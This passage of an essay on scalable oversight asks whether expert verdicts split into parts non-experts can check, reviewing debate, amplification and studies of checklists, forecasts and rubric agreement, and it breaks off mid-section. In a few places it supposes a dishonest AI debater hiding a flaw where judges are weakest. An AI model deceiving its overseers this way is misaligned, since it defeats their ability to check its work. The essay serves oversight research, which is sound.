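# Experiments to test whether expert judgement breaks into parts that non-experts can check

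## What does it mean for expert judgement to break into checkable parts?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge directly. Developers commonly train language models towards the answers that human raters prefer. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and they cannot when the answer is a million lines of code or a verdict on a body of research they have never read.

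Debate and amplification, two proposals from 2018, try to get around this problem by giving judges smaller questions. Both assume that an expert's verdict can be split into questions that weaker judges can answer, and that those answers can be combined to recover the verdict. Experiments can test whether expert judgement has that structure, and the answer may well differ between fields. A third approach, weak-to-strong training, doesn't rely on this assumption, so the results would help researchers decide which of the three to pursue.

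### One verdict, drawn as a tree

Take a medical statistician who reads the report of a clinical trial and concludes that the drug prevents strokes. The trial is invented, but its numbers are of an ordinary size. A thousand patients took the drug and 70 of them had strokes; another thousand took a placebo and 100 of them had strokes. The statistician gives one verdict, but several smaller questions sit underneath it:

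- Does the trial show that the drug prevents strokes?
  - Were the two groups comparable at the start?
    - Did a random procedure decide who got the drug?
    - Could the doctors who enrolled patients guess the next assignment?
  - Did the groups stay comparable?
    - How many patients dropped out of each group?
    - Did patients or doctors know who was taking the drug?
  - Is the difference in strokes bigger than chance would produce?
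    - Did the investigators name strokes as the main outcome before they began?
    - Does a standard test on the stroke counts give a significant result?

This is a decomposition tree, in which a question splits into smaller questions, each of which may split again. Every question is a node. The questions at the bottom, which someone answers directly from the trial report, are leaves. A node and everything below it form a subtree, such as "Did the groups stay comparable?" and its two leaves. Recombination turns answers to the parts into an answer to the whole, and it happens at every node above the leaves.

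The leaves look easy to check, since anyone who can find the right page can count dropouts, but combining the answers takes a statistician's training. Suppose that 40 patients left the drug group and 10 left the placebo group, and nobody knows whether they later had strokes. A checker who sees only that 50 of 2,000 patients (2.5%) are missing will probably call that low. A checker who sees only the gap between 70 and 100 strokes will pass it too, because it is statistically significant. Yet six more strokes among the 40 missing drug patients would be enough to lose significance at the usual 5% level. The verdict is shaky even though both leaves have acceptable answers, because the importance of one answer depends on the other. An extra question in the tree ("Could the missing patients undo the result?") can cover this, but somebody has to think of adding it.

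Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give a similar example, the best developed in the early literature, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They compare two designs for a public transit system by splitting the question into usefulness, total cost and possible risks, and then splitting cost into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. They note that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which kinds of risk a city should accept.

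### What three approaches need from the tree

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by posing smaller questions to copies of an AI model. After a fixed number of rounds, the person writes a final answer. The model then trains to produce that answer from the original question alone, and the improved model serves as the assistant next time. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work, but later the person mostly coordinates. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that ran early experiments on the idea, illustrates it with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 fast assistants, each equally capable and also given 15 minutes. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants too. For amplification to work, every question in the resulting tree must get a decent answer, and everyone who delegates must combine the answers soundly.

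Debate requires less checking. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a weaker judge, normally a human, picks a winner. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The tree here contains every argument and counter-argument that could bear on the question, but a debate covers almost none of it. Each side attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so a single path from the top question down to a leaf stands in for the rest. The judge has to answer the question at the end of that path correctly and see that the answer settles the questions above it.

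Counting prime numbers, an example Irving and colleagues use, shows how much smaller a debate is than a full amplification tree. Suppose a debater claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater defends the total with a count for each half: 95 up to 500, which is correct, and 74 above it, which is one too many. The opponent disputes the upper half. After about ten halvings, the two sides disagree over a single number, perhaps 713. The judge has only had to add until then, and now finds that 713 is 23 times 31, so it is not prime. A full amplification tree for the same count contains an answer for each of the thousand numbers.

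With perfect play and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can provably settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. The original proof let the honest debater do an astronomical amount of computation too. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a number of steps that grows manageably with the size of the problem, even against a dishonest debater with no such limit. Neither result shows whether a statistician's verdict breaks into checkable parts the way a count of primes does. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not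 work otherwise.

Debate also differs from amplification in who chooses the subquestions. A person chooses them in basic amplification, while the debaters choose them in debate. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate, since a debater may find a telling question that no human would have thought to ask. In the stroke trial, an opponent who brings up the 40 missing patients adds the subquestion that a non-expert would have left out.

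Weak-to-strong training needs no tree. It trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that the model will outperform that supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reason that a strong model may already represent the task well, so the labels need only draw out that ability. In the medical case, a junior reader might label thousands of trials as convincing or unconvincing, with a fair number of mistakes, and a strong model trained on those labels would then deliver whole verdicts. The hope is that the model learns to judge whether a trial is convincing, without copying the junior reader's mistakes.

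### Five conditions

The claim that expert judgement breaks into checkable parts contains at least five claims, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence for the others.

1. The parts determine the whole. Someone with a correct answer to every leaf, and no other information, could reach the expert's verdict. Experimenters can test this by asking experts to rate both parts and wholes and checking whether the first set of ratings predicts the second. If the tree for the stroke trial lacks the question about missing patients and the person at the top does not think to connect the two leaves, the condition fails even though every leaf is right.

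2. A judge can answer each part alone. The judge of a leaf sees only the material for that leaf and does as well as someone with the whole file. Whether 2.5% of patients is a worrying number to lose is a question that fails here, because it has no good answer until one knows the size of the effect.

3. Errors stay small as they combine. No judge is perfect, so what matters is whether a slip in one subtree washes out or spreads. If a verdict needs twenty leaves and judges get each one right 95% of the time, independently, then all twenty are right in only 36% of cases. A tree with some redundancy could do much better than that, and one whose judges share a misconception could do worse.

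4. Non-experts can judge the parts. A question can be small and still be hard. "Could the doctors who enrolled patients guess the next assignment?" fits on one line, but a reader who has never seen a trial go wrong in that way may not recognise the signs in the report.

5. The first four conditions survive someone who is trying to mislead. Honest authors of a decomposition leave flaws wherever they happen to fall. A system that gains from a false verdict will put the flaw in the leaf that judges are worst at, or choose a way of splitting the question that hides it.

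The sections that follow take the conditions in this order.

Amplification relies on the first four across the whole tree. Debate can tolerate bad judgement in places the argument never reaches, but a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to steer the argument towards those places, so debate depends most on the fifth. Amplification also depends on the fifth, since a model's answers to subquestions can mislead the person who recombines them, but its basic version does not reward a system for winning an argument.

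The founding experiments tested almost none of this. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. Having two agents debate which six pixels to reveal raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In these experiments, both methods worked when given a problem with the right structure.

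### Scoring a method against experts

Most of the experiments that matter here compare three accuracies: what weak judges manage unaided, what they manage with a method's help, and what experts manage. The share of the gap recovered puts the three into one number:

share of the gap recovered = (method's accuracy − unaided weak accuracy) ÷ (expert or ceiling accuracy − unaided weak accuracy)

If non-experts alone are right 60% of the time, experts 90%, and non-experts with assistance 75%, assistance closes 15 of the 30 percentage points between non-experts and experts, so the share is one half. Burns and colleagues introduced this measure for weak-to-strong training as "performance gap recovered", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same formula. Their ceiling is the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels, while experiments with people usually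 use expert accuracy. These ceilings measure different things, so a share of one half in one setting is not directly comparable with one half in the other.

The number needs careful interpretation even within one setting. Zero means the method added nothing, and a negative value means it did harm. When experts are barely better than non-experts, the share becomes nearly meaningless because it is divided by a tiny gap. For example, if the method raises non-experts' accuracy from 60% to 63% and experts score 64%, the share is three quarters, even though accuracy rose by only three points.

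Overall accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a failure of checking. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model splits a task into subtasks, fills in the ones it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Across 3,957 questions, panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time on their own and 64.5% with this help. But on the questions that the benchmark version of the same model got wrong, where oversight is most needed, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall gain came from people agreeing with the model more often when it was right. The comparison is not a clean causal test, and it is a poor test of decomposition in particular, because on one of the eight datasets the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people there were mostly reviewing answers. Still, the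 overall score alone would have shown only a small improvement.

### How much expert work splits at all?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided case against the whole family of proposals to align AI by splitting problems into parts. Wentworth acknowledged that some problems split well. Production lines split manufacturing, and competitive markets split the making of almost everything. But Wentworth argued that a general strategy for aligning AI has to split every subproblem it meets, and every subproblem of those, so it fails if people cannot split even one of them without losing a crucial consideration.

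Wentworth's evidence that such parts are common came from ordinary working life. When a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve hires a lawyer who knows contract law, they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Product designers and engineers have the same problem. People have had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries but have found no general solution. Wentworth also cited an Ought experiment in which people passed programming puzzles along in short shifts and mostly made no progress. The contract example closely resembles sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a more able model and held-out experts score the outcome. Wentworth expected similar results from such experiments.

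Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that human organisations differ from a tree of AI assistants in two ways that could matter a great deal. People in organisations have different interests, and they are expensive. Dai argued that economic theories of market inefficiency depend on the first difference. If everyone in the economic models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Copies of one AI model could share a goal, and they are cheap enough to run that a tree can include as much coordination as needed. Dai was not enthusiastic about amplification, but objected that Wentworth had not shown why the lessons of human offices should apply to it.

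Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is about information and would remain even among people who want the same thing. Start-ups of about twenty people, with little internal politics, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported this with the example of a shared house where, early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates had spent hours every week negotiating over who could do what. They trusted one another completely, but they still saved a great deal of effort by charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, which gave them information that goodwill could not.

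Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, added that because every node runs the same model, its builders can design an elaborate coordination protocol once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this point and concluded that someone should test such protocols on people now. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2^100 members, which might behave quite unlike any real one. This persuaded Wentworth much less, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

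Christiano and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence in 2018. They observed that organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and the difficulty of working in parallel, and took this as support for amplification. Wentworth replied to arguments of this kind that a hundred people can match any individual by letting one of them do the job. The useful comparison is between a person who holds the whole problem in mind and a group in which nobody does. Real organisations rarely provide it, because they can give the hard part to one capable employee.

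Much of the disagreement is also about how much decomposition has to achieve. Wentworth sets the highest bar, requiring that everything split. Christiano and colleagues set a very low one. If ten copies of the model working together do even 10% better than a single copy, the model still has something to learn from. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, take a position between the two. They write that decomposition is useful as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task, even if some subtasks stay difficult and experts go on disagreeing about them. Even one such subtask, though, limits how far anyone should trust the overall judgement.

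These authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal. In May 2026, they still considered it "an open question" how far research tasks in alignment meet even this middle standard. They were more pessimistic about recombination. Ten papers may each give honest evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, and no existing protocol handles that well. They suggest picking tasks that a domain expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, and measuring how much each oversight method helps the non-expert.

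## Do experts' verdicts on the parts add up to their verdict on the whole?

The simplest experiment on decomposition needs only experts. Researchers give them a set of cases, such as a hundred reports of clinical trials. For each case, the experts rate the parts (were the groups comparable, did too many patients drop out?) and give a verdict on the whole. The researchers then use a rule to combine each expert's part ratings and check whether the result matches that expert's verdict. This tests the first of the five conditions in easy circumstances. If experts' ratings of the parts don't reproduce their verdicts, non-experts' ratings are unlikely to.

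When the cases have known outcomes, researchers can also test both the combined rating and the expert's verdict against the truth. They could do this if, for example, larger trials later settled whether each drug prevents strokes. This test and the comparison with the expert can give opposite results. A rule may disagree with an expert because the parts left out something the expert knew, or because the expert was tired or gave too much weight to one vivid detail. Researchers can use the outcomes to tell these explanations apart, which they can't do by comparing the rule with the expert alone.

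Where the rule for combining the ratings comes from also matters. Sometimes it follows from mathematics. Otherwise researchers can add up the ratings with equal weights, or fit the weights to the expert's past verdicts or to outcomes. Weights fitted to past verdicts describe how the expert judges, while those fitted to outcomes may give better judgements than the expert's.

### Single games and whole series

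In the playoffs of the National Basketball Association (NBA), the first team to win four games wins the series. Anyone who forecasts each game has therefore implicitly forecast the series too. Suppose a team has a 60% chance in every game, and the result of one game doesn't affect the next. Its chances of winning the series in each possible number of games are:

- four games: 0.6⁴ = 13.0%
- five games: 4 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 20.7%
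- six games: 10 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4² = 20.7%
- seven games: 20 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ = 16.6%

The multipliers 4, 10 and 20 are the numbers of ways to arrange one, two or three losses among the games before the final win. The total is 71.0%, so someone who forecasts 60% for every game and 60% for the series has put the series forecast 11 points below what their game forecasts imply.

*A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) used this arithmetic to check forecasts by writers, analysts, commentators and executives at the sports network ESPN. Each ballot asked for one team's chance of winning each of the seven games, then for the most likely result of the series and, from 2014, for the team's chance of winning the series. The 165 experts made 1,010 forecasts of a team's chance of winning the series. For comparison, 357 readers of an ESPN basketball blog filled in 410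 ballots on two of the series.

On average, the experts' series forecasts were 6.8 percentage points away from the figure that their own game forecasts implied, compared with 12.9 points for the readers. The experts' forecasts fell within five points of the implied figure 52% of the time, and the readers' did so 34% of the time.

The experts were 6.8 points out, which is less than two points better than if they had ignored the structure of a series. They would have been 8.6 points out if they had repeated their forecast for the first game as their forecast for the series, and 8.3 points out if they had repeated the number they had used most often.

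Some of the remaining gap might not be error, because an expert may believe that winning one game changes a team's chances in the next. Green and colleagues calculated the range of series forecasts that any such belief could justify. It included 87% of the experts' forecasts and 66% of the readers'. But the range is often 20 points wide, so this is a lenient test.

None of this shows that the forecasts were accurate. An expert's forecasts for the parts can fit the forecast for the whole quite well while both are wrong, as happened in the two series that experts and readers both forecast. Over the eleven games in those series, the mean squared error was 0.318 for the experts and 0.341 for the readers, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasting 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, a lower error than either group's. The underdog happened to win both series, though, and eleven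 games are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

Six months after the 2015 playoffs, the same ESPN editor sent the experts puzzles about seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles in stated proportions. The experts had to estimate the chance of getting at least four black marbles if one was drawn from each jar. In most of the puzzles, the proportions matched the expert's own game forecasts for an earlier series, so the right answer was the series forecast those numbers implied. Forty-four experts answered 143 of these matched puzzles with an average error of 13.5 points, compared with 6.6 when the same sets of numbers had been presented as basketball. Their average error would have been lower if they had just answered with the proportion of black marbles in the first jar. In a final puzzle, every jar held 95 black marbles. Most experts answered 95%, but the correct answer is above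 99.98%.

Green and colleagues conclude that the experts combined their game forecasts by rules of thumb learned from basketball, without any general grasp of the probabilities. This is a worry for recombination because a person at an upper node of a decomposition tree receives answers that others have produced, possibly without much of their context. That situation seems closer to the jars than to the ballots. The comparison is imperfect, since the experts had made the game forecasts themselves moments before they forecast the series, whereas the marble proportions were supplied. But a person in a tree is also supplied with answers. A calculator could combine the forecasts correctly in this case because the rule is known, but nobody can write down the rule for most expert verdicts.

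### When a formula beats the expert who supplied its inputs

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors first coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had survived. The overall ratings did not predict survival time, as their correlations with it were close to zero and some had the wrong sign. Yet the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once Einhorn combined them by multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the outcome.

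The survival times showed that the doctors' judgements of the parts contained information that the doctors lost when they combined them into an overall rating. An experimenter who had compared the formula only with the overall ratings would have found that the parts did not add up to the whole, and might have concluded that decomposition had lost something important.

The contest was somewhat unfair, because regression takes its weights from the survival times, while the doctors were rating severity and had no such guide. But formulas can do well without this advantage, as another of Dawes's examples shows. At the University of Oregon, teaching staff rated 111 graduate students in psychology some years after admission. A formula used three facts from each student's application: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's first university had been. When the weights were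 fitted to the staff's ratings of some students and tested on others, the formula's predictions correlated 0.38 with the ratings. When the three facts were weighted equally, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, although this figure rests on only 23 of the students. The "outcome" here was also a set of overall expert ratings, which are a less direct measure of the truth than survival time.

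Dawes explains such results by arguing that experts know what to look for and can recognise it, but are poor at combining many unlike pieces of information. He searched the literature and found no study in which clinicians beat a statistical formula when both worked from the same coded inputs. Such comparisons exclude anything an expert might notice that nobody had thought to code.

These results are only partly encouraging for overseers of AI. They suggest that combining judgements of the parts may be easier than it looks, since a simple formula can sometimes do it better than an expert. But in Einhorn's study, doctors judged the parts by reading biopsies. If expertise consists mostly of seeing the right things, non-experts would still need experts to judge the parts, so splitting the verdict would not help them.

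Even experts find some parts harder to judge than others, and they are more likely to agree on the whole when they can agree on its parts. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) measured how well nine pathologists agreed on the standard classification of the disease and on the features used to classify it. The pathologists agreed comparatively well on whether nodules and lacunar cells, a distinctive type of tumour cell, were present. They consequently agreed best on the class of the disease that those two features define.

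### What an expert adds to the formula

A formula can also outperform experts even when it is fitted only to their own verdicts. In this method, called bootstrapping, researchers find the weights that best reproduce an expert's past judgements, then use the resulting formula in place of the expert. In one study that Dawes reports, 29 clinical psychologists used the results of a personality test to diagnose patients as neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, the formula fitted to the psychologist's judgements did better than the psychologist.

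Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, give a way of seeing why. They compare four numbers for each case: the true outcome, the prediction of the best formula available, the prediction of the formula fitted to the expert, and the expert's actual prediction. Suppose a patient lives for 12 months. The best formula predicts 14, the formula fitted to the doctor's past forecasts predicts 17, and the doctor says 20. (These figures are invented.) The doctor's total error is 8 months, and it has three sources:

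- Noise accounts for 2 months, the distance from 12 to 14. No way of weighting these features would have predicted this patient exactly.
- Weighting accounts for 3 months, the distance from 14 to 17. The doctor habitually gives some features too much or too little importance.
- Inconsistency accounts for the last 3 months, the distance from 17 to 20. On this occasion the doctor departed from their own usual policy.

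The three add up here because they all push in the same direction, but in other cases they partly cancel. Bootstrapping removes only the inconsistency, which is often enough to beat the expert. However, Hall and Oppenheimer note that a later meta-analysis found a smaller benefit when the judges had experience in the field.

If a formula matches an expert's verdicts only moderately well in a part-whole experiment, some of the mismatch may be the expert's inconsistency, which a good method of oversight should remove. But the mismatch also includes any real insight that the formula cannot express. In the stroke trial of the previous section, 40 missing patients mattered because the difference between the groups was only 30 strokes. Suppose a statistician marks the trial down for this but would have ignored the same 40 patients if the difference had been 300. Compared with a formula that gives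 missing patients a fixed weight, the statistician looks inconsistent.

Dawes argues that simple weighted sums work well when each feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction, whatever the values of the other features. The number of missing patients probably meets that requirement, since losing more patients never makes a trial more convincing. A weighted sum might therefore do well across a hundred ordinary trials but still misjudge an unusual one.

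The details of the rule for combining the parts can determine whether it beats the expert. Dawes describes an experiment in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and the formulas fitted to them about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formulas. Another researcher then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and repeated the analysis with the same officers and verdicts. This time 72% of the formulas beat their officers. So if an experiment tries only one rule and finds that the parts don't add up, the reason may be that the rule was a bad one.

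### When the checklist is worse than the expert

Studies of medical examinations, by contrast, suggest that experts' verdicts on the parts do not always add up to their verdict on the whole. In one common format, trainee doctors interview actors who play patients, while an examiner ticks off a checklist of questions to ask and steps to take. The examiner also gives a global rating of the trainee's performance. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges and colleagues, 1999) used this format to compare students, junior doctors and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors received the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. A plausible reason is that experienced doctors can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, and the checklist gives no credit for the questions they were right to skip.

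This contradicts Einhorn's result less directly than it may seem, because Einhorn compared ratings with survival, while the examination study compared them with the doctors' experience, which is only a stand-in for good care. The parts also differ, since Einhorn's doctors recorded what they saw in a biopsy, whereas an examination checklist records whether a candidate did what the people who wrote it expected. The checklist therefore tests how they divided the skill into parts as much as it tests the candidate. If it gives points for thoroughness but the skill lies in knowing what to leave out, examiners who fill it in correctly will still rank the doctors wrongly.

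Weighting the parts is also a problem. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, each weighted by importance, and graded language models' answers. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. Counting all criteria equally would give such answers a respectable score. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the total when an answer misses a safety-critical item, however many other items it gets right. The total would then no longer be a weighted sum, but it would be closer to how a doctor would react to a treatment plan that is excellent except for one lethal drug interaction.

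The whole can also look better than its parts. In another experiment that Jiang and colleagues cover, 21 language models worked through 29 standard medical cases in stages. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the early steps, where a doctor should keep several diagnoses open but the models tended to settle on one too soon. A correct final diagnosis therefore didn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

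What the judge of a part has to decide also makes a great difference. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,050 long professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note, and gave each type of task a checklist that experts had designed or validated. It scored the answers of eleven language models on coverage and F1. Coverage is the share of checklist items for which an answer has some content, right or wrong. F1 reflects how well that content matches an answer written by a person, and rises when the model's content appears in the human answer and when the human answer's content appears in the model's.

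Coverage exceeded 67%, but even the best model had an average F1 score of only 26.8 out of 100. Answers with higher coverage tended to be slightly better, but the link was weak, and it was negative on one task, summarising companies' reports on their environmental and social record. The models date from early 2025 and today's would surely score higher, but the gap between the two measures is what matters here. A non-expert can see that a legal summary has a paragraph headed "remedy sought" without knowing whether it states the right remedy. If the leaves of a tree check only that such paragraphs are present, a great deal of bad work will pass.

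Someone also has to write the questions. Ruan and colleagues report that the checklist for legal summaries took over ten hours of expert effort, and that the language models they tried could not write one as good. Experts do this work once for each type of task, so it is worth the time when there are thousands of summaries to check, but not for a research question that comes up once.

### One reader, three scores

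*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full design for AI output. In the study, 47 business experts wrote 413 questions from their professional experience, such as how a company should handle a difficult decision in a particular European market. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer would do. Six language models answered each question, and two experts independently marked every answer against the checklist and on a rubric with five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication. Each expert also ranked the six answers by preference. Marking the six answers to one question took about five hours.

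The study uses Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of answers in the same order, 0 when they agree on half of the pairs, as random rankings would, and −1 when they are reversed. The table's last column converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
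| Same expert: preference and rubric | 0.77 | 89% |
| Same expert: preference and checklist | 0.67 | 84% |
| Same expert: checklist and rubric | 0.68 | 84% |
| Two experts: preference and preference | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two experts: rubric and rubric | 0.35 | 68% |
| Two experts: checklist and checklist | 0.43 | 72% |

The upper half of the table seems to support decomposition, since an expert's checklist ticks alone reproduce most of that expert's overall ranking. The lower half is a reason for caution, because an expert's checklist predicts that expert's own preferences far better than one expert's preferences predict another's. Either each expert has a stable personal view that shows up in all three scores, or an expert's overall impression of an answer changes how they fill in the checklist.

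An expert who has read a whole answer and liked it is inclined to rate each part generously. Psychologists call this a halo effect and have documented it in human ratings since 1920. The part ratings then predict the overall verdict because they came from it, and an experimenter will conclude that the verdict breaks into parts without having tested this. In Arnal and colleagues' data, ratings of each of the five rubric qualities correlate between 0.63 and 0.82 with the average of the other four. This could be because good answers really are good in every respect, or because the experts gave similar marks for every quality under a halo effect.

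The cleanest remedy is to test whether one expert's part ratings predict the overall verdict of another expert who never saw those ratings. If they do, a halo in one person's mind can't be the reason. Arnal and colleagues report comparisons between experts only for matching scores, checklist with checklist and preference with preference. Comparing one expert's checklist with another's preferences would be very informative. Their table shows a tau of 0.34 between different experts' preferences, so if the checklist predicted another expert's preferences that well, the parts would be as good a guide as a second expert's overall verdict.

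The order of the questions can also produce the opposite distortion. The basketball experts forecast the seven games before they forecast the series, and the doctors in Einhorn's study coded the features before they rated severity. Their judgements of the parts may have influenced their verdicts on the whole. To prevent this, an experimenter can ask half of the experts for the overall verdict first, or leave several weeks between the two sets of questions.

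Having judges consider one criterion at a time is a weaker precaution. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compare types of AI judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They follow earlier advice to give AI judges one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, but they also ran the same judges on the full list at once, and their main conclusions held either way. However, a judge who receives one criterion at a time still reads the complete answer, and so can form an overall impression before the first rating. Only hiding the rest of the material would prevent that, which has drawbacks that the next section examines.

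The checklists in *EuroExec* may also understate how well verdicts on the parts predict the verdict on the whole. The question writers had to revise each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a language model met no more than 60% of the requirements. The remaining requirements are therefore ones that models tend to miss, which may not be the ones that matter most to an expert reader. This might help explain why the top two models were so close on the checklist, meeting 61.9% and 58.4% of the requirements, while experts ranked one of them first on 49.5% of the questions and the other on only 22.5%. However, counting first places exaggerates small differences, since a model whose answers were always slightly better would rank first on every question.

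### How much agreement is possible?

When experts disagree, no method can match all their verdicts. This limits the score any decomposition can reach, so a low score is hard to interpret without knowing that limit.

The limit is simple to calculate if we assume that each expert's rating is the sum of a judgement that all experts share and a personal error, and that these errors are equally large and unrelated. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of *r*, a method that recovered the shared judgement perfectly would then have a correlation of √*r* with either expert's ratings. Arnal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between two experts' rubric scores and 0.52 between their checklist scores. Even a perfect method would therefore be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.54 with one expert's rubric scores and 0.72 with one expert's checklist scores.

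Averaging over several experts raises the limit, because their personal errors partly cancel. With *k* experts, the limit is the square root of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the rubric scores, that gives 0.67 with two experts and 0.90 with ten. A part-whole experiment that collects only one overall verdict per case may therefore fail because of the expert's personal errors, even if the judgement does break into parts. Averaging doesn't remove a misconception that the experts share, so the method gets credit for reproducing it.

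A test within one person is limited instead by how well that expert agrees with their own earlier verdict. Experimenters can measure this by repeating some cases without telling the expert. Neither limit applies to a test against real outcomes, such as the survival times in Einhorn's study.

Splitting a judgement into small, factual questions doesn't make the disagreement go away. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 finance and legal professionals write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. Each criterion was supposed to be objective, to have a yes-or-no answer and to concern a single point. When independent experts reviewed the criteria, they agreed that 93.9% were valid. Then two experts marked the answers of two language models on 101 of the tasks, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement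 beyond chance that two judges achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each expert ticked about half of the boxes, chance would produce 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.589 would mean that they agreed on roughly 79% of the boxes. So the professionals largely accepted what a good answer should contain, but on perhaps one box in five they disagreed about whether a particular answer contained the required item.

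AI judges can agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, the best AI judge had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts. In *EuroExec*, an AI judge's rankings had a tau of 0.47 to 0.51 with those of individual experts, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. This can happen when the AI judge has little individual error of its own. But closer agreement doesn't mean the AI judge is better. Arnal and colleagues found that theirs exaggerated the differences between models, marking the best ones too high and the worst too low on the rubric, and they think this inflated the correlation.

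Crude shortcuts can look good for similar reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often individual human raters matched the rounded average of the other raters on six sets of material. The rate ranged from 51% to 73%, and was 55% for a set of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. On that set, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label 68% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the label averages one more rater than the target that each rater had to match. Even so, a part-whole experiment should report how well such a rule does, or readers may credit the decomposition with a score that could be reached without judging the parts.

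The limit also changes the share of the gap recovered. Suppose that unaided non-experts match an expert panel's verdicts 60% of the time and that a method raises this to 72%. If the target is a perfect score, the method has recovered 12 points of a 40-point gap, or 30%. But if an expert outside the panel matches its verdicts only 80% of the time, the gap between non-experts and experts is 20 points, and the method has recovered 60% of it.

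Better questions can sometimes raise the limit. Jiang and colleagues describe a tool called IDEA, which medical teachers use to score the reasoning in trainees' notes on patients. In the original studies, agreement between raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A redesigned version reached 0.84, though in a different study with different raters. However, designers may reach such figures by dropping whatever is hard to agree on. In the medical examinations, that may have been what separated the experienced doctors from the students.

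## What is lost when each judge sees only one part?

A judge who sees only one part of a report can't be swayed by a halo effect from the rest, but may also miss something they need. Amplification can't avoid this risk, because a tree of subquestions is of little use if everyone who answers one has to read the entire source. So the second of the five conditions, that a judge can answer each part without seeing the others, needs its own experiment.

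### Changing only what the judge can see

The basic design has two arms, with the same cases, questions, instructions and kind of judge in both. In one arm the judges are context-limited: each sees only the material for one question, plus any answers passed up from below. In the other arm each judge also sees the full source. The difference between the arms is the cost of limited context:

cost of limited context = accuracy with the full source − accuracy with limited context

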